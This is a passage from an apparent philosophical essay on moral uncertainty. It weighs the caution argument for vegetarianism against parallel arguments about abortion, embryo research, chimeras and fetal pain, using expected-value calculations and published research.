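Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that embryos have full moral status, and who weighs their deaths accordingly, should treat natural embryo loss as equivalent to between 0.9 million and 2 million human deaths a year. Malaria, by comparison, kills around 600,000 people a year. Doctors can't currently prevent most early losses, many of which result from chromosomal abnormalities, but a death toll this high would be a reason to pay for more research, as it is with other diseases.

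Very few people, including those who oppose abortion, think embryo loss deserves anything like this much attention. Their credence may be far below 1%, or they may not think small credences should guide their choices in this way. Żuradzki quotes a Thomist scholar (a follower of Thomas Aquinas) who infers that early embryos are not persons, since it would be odd for God to let so many persons die needlessly. This inference is weak, because in many past societies close to half of all children died before adulthood, and those children were still persons.

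Critics of the pro-life movement also use embryo loss to accuse its members of inconsistency. Simkulet (2021), in *The Moral Significance of Abortion Inconsistency Arguments*, defends the charge that opponents of abortion largely ignore miscarriages and surplus embryos from fertility treatment. Nicholas Colgrove, Bruce Blackshaw and Daniel Rodger reply that such people may have other beliefs that explain their priorities, or may be helping in other ways. They add that even if opponents of abortion are hypocrites, this would not show that they are wrong about abortion.

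The belief that killing is much worse than letting die could explain their priorities. *Evangelium Vitae* relies on a related distinction. It condemns euthanasia but allows a dying patient to refuse burdensome treatment, and allows doctors to relieve pain even at some risk of shortening life, as long as they don't intend the death. A scientist who takes an embryo apart for its cells intends to kill it, whereas a couple trying to conceive know that some of their embryos may die but don't intend those deaths.

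This reply explains why someone might oppose embryo research without campaigning against natural embryo loss, but it doesn't explain a complete lack of interest in that loss. People who think it worse to kill a child than to let one die still pay for research into childhood diseases. The distinction between killing and letting die also helps vegetarians, who would otherwise face a similar objection about the huge numbers of wild animals that die young. A person can refuse to kill pigs without taking responsibility for all those wild animals.

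The distinction also matters for research. Suppose a project will destroy 1,000 embryos and has a 5% chance of producing a treatment that saves 10,000 people, for an expected 500 lives saved. At a credence of 1%, the project also causes the equivalent of 10 deaths.

| How much worse killing is than letting die | Expected wrong of destroying the embryos | Expected value of the lives saved |
|---|---|---|
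| No worse | 10 | 500 |
| 1,000 times worse | 10,000 | 500 |

If killing is no worse than letting die, the research seems clearly justified, but natural embryo loss is an enormous moral problem. If killing is 1,000 times worse, natural loss matters far less, but a credence of only 0.05% makes the moral risk as great as the benefit. People who use the distinction between killing and letting die to set aside natural loss therefore have a stronger reason to oppose embryo research.

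### Human-pig chimeras

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an exchange about a different kind of embryo. *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* (Koplin and Wilkinson, 2019) discusses a technique that might allow scientists to grow human organs inside pigs. Scientists would disable the genes that a pig embryo needs to grow a particular organ, and inject human stem cells to grow it instead. The resulting animal is called a chimera because it combines cells from two species. Some human cells might also end up in its brain, and many people worry that it could develop a mind like a human's, so that killing it for its organs would be like killing a person.

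Koplin and Wilkinson argue that similar doubts apply to ordinary pigs. Nobody knows exactly what mental abilities pigs have, or which abilities give a being full moral status. In one experiment, a large pig repeatedly followed a smaller one to hidden food and pushed it aside. The smaller pig learned to wait until its rival was far away or busy, as if it understood what the other pig could see. Chimeras may be more likely than ordinary pigs to have full moral status, but their organs would save lives, whereas pork only satisfies people's tastes. Koplin and Wilkinson conclude that moral uncertainty counts at least as strongly against farming pigs for meat as against farming chimeras for their organs. *How should we treat beings of uncertain moral status?* (Koplin and Wilkinson, 2019) extends the argument to research on monkeys.

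A critic could reply that farmers might kill the chimeras before they developed any special abilities. Koplin and Wilkinson answer with an example in which doctors create a human infant for its kidneys and kill it a few minutes after birth. The infant has not developed an adult's abilities either, but killing it would obviously be wrong. They infer that killing a chimera that would have developed such abilities would be no better.

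King notices that this reasoning also applies to embryos. If abilities a being would develop later make its moral status uncertain now, people should also be cautious about pig embryos, and even about mixtures of eggs and sperm. King recognises this as the argument from potential, familiar from abortion debates. His example is pig embryos, but the point is stronger for human embryos, because hardly anybody doubts that one that survives to adulthood will have full moral status.

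Koplin and Wilkinson could respond that a newborn already has a mind that would continue into its later life, while an early embryo has none. This response is close to the identity objection to the Deprivation Argument. Someone who is unsure whether that objection succeeds can't use it to remove all doubt about embryos.

In *How should we treat human–pig chimeras, non-chimeric pigs and other beings* (2019), their reply to the commentaries, Koplin and Wilkinson acknowledge the force of several criticisms and contest only David Resnik's. Resnik thinks opponents of pig farming need substantial evidence that the majority is wrong, because society broadly accepts the practice. If he were right, the same reasoning would help defend other accepted practices, including fertility treatment that leaves spare embryos.

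King also questions one of the principles that Koplin and Wilkinson consider. It allows people to risk seriously harming beings of full moral status only if they can't get the same benefit without that risk. King points out that it would permit farming chimeras, since patients are dying for lack of organs, and would even permit harming them for cosmetic benefits unavailable any other way. He would add a requirement that the benefit be large enough to justify the harm. The amended principle would rule out using embryos where adult stem cells would work just as well, but might allow important research that needs embryos.

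### The fourteen-day limit

In 1984, a British government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a compromise that would allow scientists to experiment on embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted similar rules. At around fourteen days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. After this, an embryo normally can't split into twins.

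A younger embryo can still split into twins, which is a reason to doubt that it is already a particular individual. Two embryos can also fuse and develop into one person. Żuradzki reports that some Catholic scholars therefore deny that an embryo can have a soul before the primitive streak forms. Moller concedes in a note that, even if people are organisms, an embryo in its first two weeks may not yet be one. None of this is conclusive, since a flatworm that can be cut into two living worms is still one worm before the cut.

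The fourteen-day limit on embryo research makes most sense for people who are uncertain about the embryo's moral status. A person whose credence in that status rises at around two weeks could reasonably allow destructive research before then and forbid it afterwards. Someone who is sure that embryos have full moral status from fertilisation can't accept destructive research in the first fourteen days, while those who are sure that moral status begins with sentience have no reason to stop so early.

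Oddie points out that the limit makes all embryo experiments lethal, because scientists must not let the embryos develop any further. One reason for the limit is that an experiment might damage an embryo and harm the person it would become. The limit therefore protects a possible future person by ensuring that the embryo dies, which is an odd precaution if the embryo might already have a right to life.

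For decades the limit hardly affected scientists' work, because they could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for twelve to thirteen days and stopped because of the limit. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its guidelines in 2021 to let regulators consider longer experiments case by case. In late 2024, Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days, which would require Parliament to change the law. Supporters hope that research on the third and fourth weeks of development will help explain miscarriages and birth defects.

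On the expected-value test, these possible benefits are a reason to reconsider the limit even if nobody has changed their mind about embryos, because stopping at fourteen days now means giving up more than it did in 1990. But an embryo in its fourth week can no longer become twins, and its heart has begun to beat. People who accepted the original limit because they doubted that a younger embryo was an individual have a reason to be more cautious about an older one.

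## The reply from the costs of pregnancy

Leaving spare embryos in a freezer requires a couple to give up very little, while continuing an unwanted pregnancy places a heavy burden on a woman. People who accept the argument about meat but not the one about abortion most often point to this difference. For Isobel, the burden includes the use of her body and effects on her health and plans.

People who give this reply can admit that killing a fetus may be seriously wrong. They claim only that the same moral risk can be a good enough reason to give up a small pleasure but not to bear a heavy burden. The strength of the reply therefore depends on each person's circumstances. It does little to justify abortion for a woman who would hardly mind being pregnant, and a lot to justify eating meat for a man who would fall ill without it.

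### Guerrero's pregnant woman

Guerrero tests his rule on the case of a woman for whom continuing a pregnancy would be a small burden. She is ten weeks pregnant and wonders whether her fetus has the same moral status as a newborn. If it does, she thinks abortion would be wrong, and she would not have one. She makes a considerable effort to answer the question but can't. If she continued the pregnancy, she would give the child up for adoption. She would rather not be pregnant for another six months, but she finds pregnancy only mildly inconvenient and even likes some aspects of it. She is reasonably unworried about her long-term health. She became pregnant through voluntary sex, and her partner will support whatever she decides. She doesn't believe that anything of substantial moral significance compels her to have an abortion, but she has one anyway.

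Guerrero accepts that she is probably blameworthy under Don't Know, Don't Kill, and he finds this plausible. Like Douglas with his pig, she knows that she may be doing something seriously wrong and has no strong reason to do it. He also thinks her circumstances are so unusual that some people would call them contrived.

Guerrero thinks many women who have abortions differ from her in one of two ways. Some reasonably believe they are not uncertain about the moral status of fetuses, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Others reasonably believe that something morally significant compels them. A woman may fear that a child would interfere with her plans and happiness, or that she would struggle to raise it financially and emotionally. She may worry about pregnancy and birth themselves, including the danger to her health. Or she may expect other people to shun or punish her for having a child in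 her situation. Guerrero thinks any of these concerns could be substantial enough in some cases, and concludes that his rule condemns only "a clear minority" of abortions.

He offers no evidence about how large this minority is, and its size would be hard to find out because it depends on what women believe about fetuses and about their own reasons. Adoption also weakens some of the reasons on his list. He says people should judge a woman's belief by the options she has when she decides, and adoption is often one of them. When it is, the difficulty of raising a child can't do much to justify an abortion, and the justification has to rest mainly on pregnancy, birth and separation from the child.

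### Jensen's answer to his friend

Robert Jensen gives a more political version of the reply in his Common Dreams essay. When his friend asked whether caution would also support a ban on abortion, he answered that the context was different, because most people can flourish without eating animals. In a patriarchal society, he writes, women often do not control the conditions under which men have sex with them, and so do not always control their own fertility. He argues that women's liberation therefore requires access to abortion, and concludes that the cautious position is to let women choose.

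Jensen adds that the balance could change in a society with true gender justice. His support for abortion rights therefore depends on present social conditions, whereas Thomson's argument about the violinist would apply in any society.

Jensen's friend had asked about a ban, and Jensen mainly discusses what the law should allow. He says less about what Isobel should do if the law leaves the choice to her. The injustice he describes may explain why she became pregnant and why her burden is so heavy, but it would give less support to a woman like the one Guerrero describes, who chose to have sex and has a helpful partner.

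Jensen also makes an exception for himself by eating dairy products, partly because he has serious food allergies and would struggle to stay healthy on a vegan diet. Dairy farming kills animals too, so he accepts some moral risk to protect his health. This is consistent with his view of abortion, since in both cases he thinks a person may take a moral risk when avoiding it would be too great a burden.

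### What women lose

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco have tried to measure what happens to women who want an abortion and cannot get one. ANSIRH's *The Turnaway Study* is named after women whom clinics turned away because their pregnancies were too advanced. Earlier studies often compared women who had abortions with women who chose to continue their pregnancies, but these groups differ in many ways. The Turnaway researchers instead compared women who had all sought abortions.

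Between 2008 and 2010 the researchers recruited about 1,000 women at 30 clinics and interviewed them by phone every six months for five years. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years*, a paper from the project, reports that the two main groups were 231 women whom the clinics turned away and 452 who had abortions within two weeks of the limit. A third group had abortions in the first trimester. The study left out women who sought abortions because of fetal abnormalities.

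The women on either side of the limit were similar when they arrived at the clinic, so later differences between them probably result from whether they got the abortion. The group that clinics turned away did worse in several respects:

- **Money.** Foster, Biggs and colleagues (2018), in *Socioeconomic outcomes of women who receive and women who are denied*, found that these women had higher odds of living in poverty, and ANSIRH describes the odds as four times greater. Miller, Wherry and Foster (2023), in *The Economic Consequences of Being Denied an Abortion*, compared the two groups' finances over ten years and found a large increase in financial distress that lasted for several years.
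- **Health.** Gerdts, Dobkin and colleagues (2016), in *Side Effects, Physical Health Consequences, and Mortality Associated with Abortion and Birth*, found that some women who gave birth reported potentially life-threatening complications, such as eclampsia and severe bleeding, while none of those who had abortions did. Women who gave birth also had to limit their physical activity for three times as long. One woman whom a clinic had turned away died of a condition that is more dangerous in pregnancy.
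- **Relationships and plans.** According to the Scholars Strategy Network, women who had abortions experienced a reduction in violence from the men involved, while women who gave birth remained exposed to it. ANSIRH adds that women who could not get an abortion were less likely to have ambitious plans for the coming year.

Priscilla Coleman argues that too few of the eligible women took part in the study and that too many dropped out. According to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, the researchers lost touch with 39% of the women who had first-trimester abortions and 50% of those who gave birth. Biggs, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Turnaway Study*, reply that such losses are normal over five years, and that the women who dropped out had been no different in health or finances at the start from those who stayed. This is reassuring, but some of them may still have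 left because of something that happened later.

The findings also don't measure exactly what Isobel would lose. The women whom clinics turned away were 23 weeks pregnant on average, close to Isobel's stage but much further along than Guerrero's woman. Gretchen Sisson and colleagues reported in 2017 that only about 9% of those who gave birth after being turned away chose adoption. Much of the poverty in the study therefore probably came from raising a child, which Isobel would avoid. She would also be choosing to continue her pregnancy, and might feel differently about it from a woman whom a clinic had turned away.

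Death in childbirth is rare in rich countries. The US National Center for Health Statistics counted 18.6 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 2023, or about one in 5,400. If Isobel's death would be a loss of 1,000, this risk adds only about 0.2 to her expected loss. If her burden is heavy, it is mainly because of things that are certain or common. She will be pregnant for months and give birth, and about a third of American births are by caesarean section, which is major abdominal surgery.

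### What people lose by giving up meat

Most people can give up meat without harming their health. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the main professional association of American dietitians, said in a 2025 position paper that well-planned vegetarian and vegan diets can be nutritionally adequate for adults and have long-term health benefits. The paper covers only adults who are not pregnant or breastfeeding, while the Academy's 2016 position endorsed such diets at every stage of life. The narrower scope doesn't mean the diets are unsafe for everyone else. The German Nutrition Society said in 2024 that it had too little evidence to recommend for or against vegan diets for children and pregnant or breastfeeding women.

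For Harry, then, giving up meat would mostly mean losing a taste he enjoys, along with some effort in planning meals and some awkwardness when eating at other people's homes. A few people have allergies or illnesses that make a vegetarian diet much harder. They can give the same reply as Isobel, provided that they eat only as much meat as they need.

### Working out the numbers

Under the expected-value test, the greater burden of pregnancy may not be enough to justify abortion. Suppose a woman has 10% credence that her fetus has full moral status, and thinks that killing a being with this status would be a wrong of size 1,000. Continuing the pregnancy would be a burden of 60. If abortion is wrong whenever the fetus has full moral status, the expected wrong is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. This is more than 60, so by this test she should continue the pregnancy, even though her burden is thirty times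 as large as Harry's pleasure of 2.

She may also have some confidence in Thomson's argument that a woman can refuse the use of her body even to a being with full moral status. Suppose she is 60% confident that abortion would be permissible even if the fetus had that status. Abortion is then wrong only if the fetus has full status and Thomson is mistaken, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. The expected wrong falls to 40, which is less than her burden of 60, so having the abortion is now the better choice.

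The 10% has to be her credence about the fetus's status, not her credence that abortion is wrong. If she has already taken Thomson's argument into account and still thinks there is a 10% chance that abortion is wrong, she can't reduce the figure again for the same reason.

In the following table, each row after the first changes one of her four figures.

| Change | Expected wrong of abortion | Cost of continuing | Better choice |
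|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | Abortion |
| Credence in full status is 20% | 80 | 60 | Continuing |
| Killing is a wrong of 2,000 | 80 | 60 | Continuing |
| Credence in Thomson's view is 30% | 70 | 60 | Continuing |
| Continuing costs 30 | 40 | 30 | Continuing |

The answer changes if her credence in full moral status rises above 15%, if the wrong is greater than 1,500, if her credence in Thomson's view falls below 40%, or if her burden is less than 40. None of these changes is large, so two thoughtful women in similar circumstances could easily get opposite answers.

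Harry's answer is harder to change. If he also has 10% credence in a wrong of 1,000, his expected wrong is 100 and his pleasure is only 2. Thomson's argument doesn't help him, because a pig in a slaughterhouse is not using anybody's body. Even if some other argument reduced his expected wrong to 40, he should still order the vegetarian dish. A similar reduction changes the woman's answer because her burden is much larger than his pleasure.

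Thomson's argument also deserves more credence for some pregnancies than for others. Her example is closest to pregnancy after rape, because kidnappers have connected the violinist by force to the person he depends on. Moller notes that a woman may be partly responsible for risking the fetus's dependence on her, which complicates the comparison. A person can also be unsure whether an abortion only ends the woman's support, as disconnecting the violinist does, or kills the fetus more directly.

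Thomson herself thought that the size of the burden mattered. In her 1971 essay, she wrote that it would be indecent for a woman in her seventh month to have an abortion just to avoid postponing a trip abroad. So when the burden is small, as it is for the woman in Guerrero's example, a woman has less to weigh against the moral risk and less reason to be confident that she may refuse to continue the pregnancy.

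### A burden can permit an abortion without requiring it

The calculation puts a woman's burden on the same scale as the wrong she risks. Moller counts such burdens as costs, not as opposing moral risks, so they don't imply that continuing the pregnancy might be wrong. He compares the woman to a parent who could ruin his own life to give his child a small pleasure. The parent has no duty to do this, but doing it wouldn't be immoral, even if it would be crazy.

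This distinction doesn't change the total on the expected-value test, because a burden of 60 counts as much as an expected wrong of 60. But it matters a great deal to anyone who compares only moral reasons. Moller reads Ted Lockhart as asking people to assume that only moral norms matter. The woman's burden would then not count, and even a small chance that abortion is wrong would rule it out. Moller rejects Lockhart's conclusion for this reason.

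The distinction also causes trouble for Guerrero. On the reading he prefers, a woman is compelled to have an abortion only if she believes she has decisive moral reason to have one. Many women may think that their plans and health make abortion permissible without thinking it would be wrong to continue the pregnancy. Read literally, Don't Know, Don't Kill implies that these women are blameworthy if they are unsure about the fetus's status, and the women it counts as blameworthy might then no longer be a clear minority.

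Guerrero recognises part of this problem. He cites arguments by Thomson and Frances Kamm that a woman may save her own life at the expense of the fetus's, and arguments by others that she may decide what happens inside her body even when her life is not in danger. He acknowledges that these arguments are mostly about whether abortion is permissible, but suggests that similar ones could be made about when a woman may reasonably feel morally compelled to have one. It would be simpler to amend the rule to excuse a killing when a substantial reason makes it permissible. The amended rule would still condemn Douglas, whose reason for killing the pig is not substantial.

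Some burdens do create duties because they fall on other people. Many women who seek abortions already have children, and ANSIRH reports that being unable to get an abortion has serious effects on those children too. A mother who thinks another child would leave her unable to care properly for the children she has may reasonably believe she ought to have an abortion. Moller's parent has no such duty because he would be sacrificing only himself.

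Some moral theories go further and allow no options. Classical utilitarians count a woman's own welfare equally with everyone else's, so if continuing the pregnancy would do more harm than good overall, they think she ought to end it. MacAskill and colleagues point out that demanding duties to the poor could also require an abortion. Moller concedes that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, may be unable to accept his distinction between options and duties, but he counts this against their theory. But someone with some credence in such a theory can't dismiss it so easily.

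These views can change the result in a close case. Suppose the woman has no credence in Thomson's argument, so that the expected wrong of abortion is 100, and the burden of pregnancy on her is 60. If she also has 10% credence that continuing the pregnancy would be a wrong of size 200, this adds 20 to the case for abortion, bringing it to 80, which is still less than 100. At 25% credence it adds 50, bringing the case for abortion to 110, which is enough to favour it. But the utilitarian would also count the happiness of the future child, which could make continuing the pregnancy the better choice on that theory too. The mother with children to look after has a stronger argument, since most moral views recognise duties to one's own children.

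### When the possible wrong is enormous

The calculation also raises the worry that a large enough possible wrong would outweigh any ordinary burden. If a woman thinks there is an even chance that her fetus has the moral status of a person, perhaps only a threat to her health could justify an abortion. The same worry led Guerrero to reject an expected-value reading of his own rule.

In the worked example, this happens if the wrong of killing is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The expected wrong is then 1,000 without Thomson's argument and 400 with it, compared with a burden of 60. The woman would have to be more than 94% confident in Thomson's view for abortion to be the better choice.

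Guerrero replies that the objection applies with this force only to women who think the chance is about even. This reply helps him little, because if the wrong is set at 10,000, a credence of 10% is more than enough for the objection to apply. He also rejects the calculation itself, partly because of what it implies about abortion, but that reason won't persuade a critic who is unsure whether abortion is permissible.

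Thomson's argument supports a better reply. If she is right, a woman's claim to her own body doesn't have to outweigh the value of the fetus's life, because the fetus has no right to use her body. Killing the fetus would then not be an enormous wrong that only an enormous burden could justify. But anyone who isn't certain of her argument has to allow for the chance that it is mistaken, and on the expected-value test, even that chance would be decisive if the wrong were large enough.

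A defender of the cost reply therefore has to limit the size of the wrong. One approach is to look at how much people think they should bear to avoid risking a death. Few people think everyone should give up driving, which suggests that avoiding an ordinary burden can justify a small chance of even the gravest wrong. But almost nobody would defend a driver who took a 4% or 10% risk of killing someone on the way to work.

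### A lifetime of eating meat

The comparison so far has been between one abortion and one dinner, which may be unfair to the vegetarian side because most people who eat meat do so for decades. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, estimated in its 2013 *Meat Atlas* that the average German eats 1,094 animals in a lifetime, including 945 chickens but not counting fish.

If wrongs add up and killing a fetus with full moral status has a wrongness of 1,000, then killing 1,094 animals is at least as bad as long as each death has a wrongness of about 0.9. Someone who thinks an animal's death might be even a thousandth as bad as a person's could therefore see a lifetime of eating meat as a greater moral risk than an abortion. This helps answer critics who say that a vegetarian who supports abortion rights is worrying about the lesser wrong.

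But the pleasure of eating meat adds up too. Suppose each animal's death is a wrong of 1 if animals matter, Harry's credence that they do is 10%, and the meat from each animal gives him enjoyment worth 0.05 on the same scale. The expected wrong is then 0.1 per animal, twice his enjoyment. For all 1,094 animals, the expected wrong is about 109 and his enjoyment about 55, so the ratio is the same. The number of animals makes the decision more important, but it doesn't make the argument for giving up meat any stronger.

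Many people will also deny that the wrongs add up in this way. They may think that no number of chicken deaths could be as bad as killing one person, just as no number of mild headaches could be. On this view, if a fetus has full moral status and the animals don't, killing the fetus is worse than killing any number of them. But if the animals also have a right to life, a lifetime of eating meat could involve more than a thousand wrongs, each comparable to killing a person.

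A person can also reduce the risk from eating meat without giving up all meat. Moller calls this "half the risk for half the taste". Somebody who gave up only chicken, and didn't replace it with other small animals, would avoid about 86% of the deaths in the German estimate and could still eat beef and pork. Isobel can't compromise in this way, because she must either continue the pregnancy or end it.

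## The reply from sentience

The reply from costs does little to distinguish Harry's case from that of a woman who hardly minds being pregnant, or of a couple who could leave their spare embryos in the freezer. Sentience offers another way to distinguish them. A pig can almost certainly suffer, while an embryo a few days old has no nervous system and an early fetus has only a rudimentary one. If people owe caution only to beings that might be able to suffer, Harry should order the vegetarian dish, but a woman in early pregnancy takes almost no moral risk by having an abortion.

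### Colb and Dorf's criterion

In their book *Beating Hearts*, Colb and Dorf (2016) defend this combination of views. They ask why few people belong to both the animal rights and pro-life movements, when both want to protect innocent beings from human violence. Their explanation is that most opponents of abortion think being human is enough for a right to life, while most supporters of animal rights think an animal can have this right without being human.

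Colb and Dorf side with the animal rights movement. They argue that the most basic rights, including the rights not to be killed and not to be made to suffer, rest on sentience. In *The Sentience Criterion*, Colb and Dorf (2017) write that people therefore have a duty to be vegan except in extreme circumstances. They also hold that an abortion before the fetus is sentient harms nobody, because there is not yet anyone to harm. Once the fetus is sentient, they think a woman ought not to have an abortion without a good reason, such as a substantial risk to her health, but they would not let the state force her to remain pregnant.

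*Beating Hearts* bases its case for veganism on premises that most people who eat meat already accept. According to Engel's (2017) reconstruction in *Review of Beating Hearts*, everyone agrees that it is wrong to make animals suffer or kill them for no good reason. Since people can eat well without meat, they have no good reason to kill animals for food.

This argument does not depend on moral uncertainty, since Colb and Dorf think their criterion is correct. To answer the parallel objection with it, a person has to add that even a serious chance of sentience is a reason for caution. She can then give the benefit of the doubt to a fish but not to an embryo.

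Nobis (2016), reviewing *Beating Hearts*, thinks that vegetarians who support abortion rights hardly need a book to clear them of inconsistency, because the principle that sentient beings have rights implies nothing about beings that aren't sentient. He is right about the logic, but his point helps only people who are sure that sentience is what matters, and the parallel objection is about people who have doubts.

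### Why a painless death would be a harm

If suffering were all that mattered, farmers could answer the argument about meat by killing happy animals painlessly. Colb and Dorf reply that even animals sold as "free range" almost never lead happy lives or die without pain. But they also want to claim that a painless death would wrong a pig, and they need a reason that doesn't also apply to an early fetus.

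Colb and Dorf use the case of a woman who was frozen in an accident and later revived. Like an early fetus, she felt nothing while frozen, yet letting her die would clearly have been worse than never creating her. They compare this difference to the endowment effect, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to get it. They turn this psychological observation into the moral claim that taking something from a being harms it in a way that failing to give it a benefit does not. They argue that a pig already has a life to lose, whereas ending a pregnancy before the fetus is sentient only fails to give a life to someone who doesn't yet exist.

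In a Boston University Law Review symposium on the book, Cassuto (2017) offers a different explanation in *The Value of Existence*. He argues that people and animals gather their earlier experiences at each moment into a self that continues over time, and that killing them interrupts this process, which has not begun in an early fetus. Colb and Dorf answer that this standard is too strict, because it implies that people with severe memory loss have no interest in staying alive. They concede that they may have no fully satisfying account of what makes a being the same individual from one moment to the next, but note that the problem is as serious for humans as for pigs, and nobody takes it as permission to kill humans.

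The philosopher Engel shares Colb and Dorf's opposition to eating animals, but he argues that an early fetus can be harmed. He defines harming a being as making it worse off than it would otherwise have been. Colb and Dorf think that grinding up a newly hatched chick harms it partly because the chick loses a life worth living. A healthy fetus that dies before it is sentient also loses such a life. Engel adds that a woman who drinks heavily in the first three months of pregnancy, and then stops, can cause lasting damage. It seems natural to say that she harmed the fetus when she drank, months before it could feel anything.

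Colb and Dorf could answer the drinking example by saying that the victim is the child who is later born with a disability. An act can harm someone who doesn't exist yet, just as a builder's mistake can injure a child born years later. After an abortion, there is no later child to be harmed. But this answer doesn't refute Engel's definition. His definition is close to the Deprivation Argument and faces the same dispute about whether the fetus and the later child are one individual. Engel concludes only that an early abortion needs a good enough reason. A reader who finds his definition even somewhat plausible still has to weigh some moral risk.

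Colb and Dorf's view of discarded meat suggests that they care about more than sentience. They object to eating a slice of pepperoni pizza that would otherwise be thrown away, even though eating it doesn't increase demand for meat. They worry that it weakens a person's habits and sets a bad example, but they also think it is disrespectful, as eating human flesh would be. A dead pig can no longer suffer, so this respect must be for the animal it used to be. Someone who opposes abortion could say that an embryo deserves respect for the person it may become. Colb and Dorf would have to reply that a past individual was real and a future one may never exist, which is the claim that Engel disputes.

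### Rats and newborn babies

Camosy is a Catholic theologian who opposes both abortion and factory farming. In *Anti-Abortion Pro-Lifers and Animal Protection Pro-Lifers Have a Golden Opportunity* (2017), he argues that any trait chosen as the basis of moral status will have unacceptable results. A demanding trait like rationality would exclude newborn babies, while an undemanding one like sentience would make rats count exactly as much as people.

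Colb and Dorf are comfortable giving rats moral consideration. They think it means little to say that a rat counts "exactly the same" as a human, because a rat needs only to be left alone, while humans also need schools and votes. This leaves open whether killing a rat is as bad as killing a person, which is the most important question here.

Most people will say it isn't, perhaps because a person has a richer mental life and more to lose. They can still hold that sentience gives a being moral status, and let the degree of status depend on its other capacities. Peter Singer takes this approach when he asks opponents of abortion to give a fetus the same standing as an animal with similar awareness. On this view, a fetus that has just become sentient may count for less than an adult pig. This strengthens the reply from sentience, because even a late abortion would then be a smaller wrong than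 killing a person. But a newborn baby's mental life is not much richer than a late fetus's, so the view also makes killing the baby a smaller wrong, which brings back Camosy's problem about newborns.

### When a fetus might feel pain

Nobis complains that *Beating Hearts* never says when a fetus becomes sentient. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists has reviewed the question several times. According to a case study for the REF, the national assessment of British university research, the College concluded in 2010 that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks, because most neuroscientists believed that pain requires the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Doctors count these weeks from the woman's last period, about two weeks before conception.

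The College updated its review in December 2022, and *RCOG update on fetal awareness* (Fitzgerald, 2024) presents the evidence. A fetus moves from about seven and a half weeks, but its spinal cord and brainstem produce these movements on their own. In the second trimester it pulls away from a needle, which may also be a reflex. Sensory signals travel to the cortex along nerve fibres from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and these fibres don't grow into the cortex until 23–24 weeks.

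Much of the other evidence comes from premature babies. In one study, babies born before 28 weeks reacted more strongly to a nappy change than to a heel prick for a blood test. Babies' faces did not respond differently to a heel prick than to a light touch until about 33 weeks. Fitzgerald concludes that a fetus is unlikely to perceive pain before then.

These results don't rule out pain. A baby that reacts the same way to a prick and a touch might find both unpleasant, or might feel a difference that its face can't yet express. Taken strictly, the 33-week figure would mean that a baby born at 30 weeks probably feels no pain when a nurse pricks its heel, which many parents and nurses would find hard to believe.

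For many years the psychologist Stuart Derbyshire was sure that a fetus could not feel pain before the last trimester. He changed his mind, and in 2020 he and a co-author who disagrees with him about abortion argued that neuroscience can't rule out pain between 12 and 24 weeks. Some of their evidence comes from adults. One patient still felt pain despite extensive damage to the parts of the cortex thought to produce it. In another study, people born unable to feel pain showed activity in those parts when researchers applied a stimulus that would hurt anyone else. If the cortex is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain, its immaturity is weaker evidence that a fetus can't feel pain than scientists had thought.

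Even if some kind of cortex is necessary, a fetus may have a substitute. From about 12 weeks, fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex. In young ferrets, sounds produce organised activity in the subplate much like that seen later in the cortex. A fetus could perhaps have an immediate painful sensation without being aware that it is the one in pain. Fitzgerald, however, interprets these early connections as guiding the growth of the cortex rather than carrying sensations.

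In *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, Derbyshire (2026) writes that he now thinks a fetus is developed enough by around 18 weeks for a simple experience of pain to be possible. He adds that there is still no way to show conclusively whether it is in pain, and that there may never be one.

On any of these estimates, most abortions take place before fetal pain is a serious possibility. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that about 93% of the abortions reported to it in 2022 took place by 13 weeks, and about 1% at 21 weeks or later. Nobis cites nearly the same figures for 2012. In England and Wales, nearly 90% of abortions in 2022 took place before ten weeks.

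The reply from sentience therefore works well for the woman in Guerrero's example, who is ten weeks pregnant and for whom the reply from costs did not work. Agnes, at twelve weeks, is at the edge of the period that Derbyshire and his co-author considered. Isobel is at twenty weeks, when the Royal College considers pain unlikely and Derbyshire considers it possible. She can't be sure that her fetus feels nothing, but she may still think pain unlikely and rely partly on how much a pregnancy would burden her.

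### Pain relief and late abortion

A doctor can give the fetus an anaesthetic before an abortion. This would reduce the risk of suffering without requiring the woman to continue her pregnancy, much as stunning a pig before slaughter reduces its suffering without sparing its life. Neither precaution will be enough for anyone who thinks that a sentient being also has a right to life. For people who care only about suffering, an anaesthetic may remove most of the moral risk of a late abortion, but stunning would do less to justify eating factory-farmed pork, since the pig may suffer for months before it dies.

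Derbyshire doubts that giving pain relief is always the cautious choice. He argues that caution makes sense only when it is clear whether acting or not acting would do less harm. An extra procedure may add to the woman's risk, and nobody can show that the fetus benefits. He concludes in *What we can say about fetal pain* that current knowledge gives no reason to change how doctors perform abortions. Harry's choice meets Derbyshire's condition much more clearly, because he gives up so little by being cautious.

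The reply from sentience counts against abortions close to birth. A fetus at 35 weeks has the same brain as a premature baby of that age, so if sentience gives pigs a right to life, it gives the fetus one too. Colb and Dorf accept this, and say that people who care about animals should try to reduce late abortions by making contraception and early abortion easier to get.

Colb and Dorf say little about which reasons would justify a late abortion. Tuerkheimer (2017), in *Of Abortion and Animals*, doubts that anyone should condemn a woman who aborts a sentient fetus, even if her reasons concern money, family or work. Colb and Dorf agree that people should be slow to judge a woman whose circumstances they don't know, but insist that some of these decisions are wrong.

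Engel asks them what makes the last four months of an unwanted pregnancy different from two other cases. He thinks a mother whose own milk is the only food available for her healthy newborn may not let the baby starve just to be free of breastfeeding, and a father may not kill his baby to avoid eighteen years of child support. The obvious answer is that pregnancy and birth are harder on the body than breastfeeding, let alone paying money. That is the reply from costs again, and it has to justify late abortions without the reply from sentience.

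### Mammals, fish and insects

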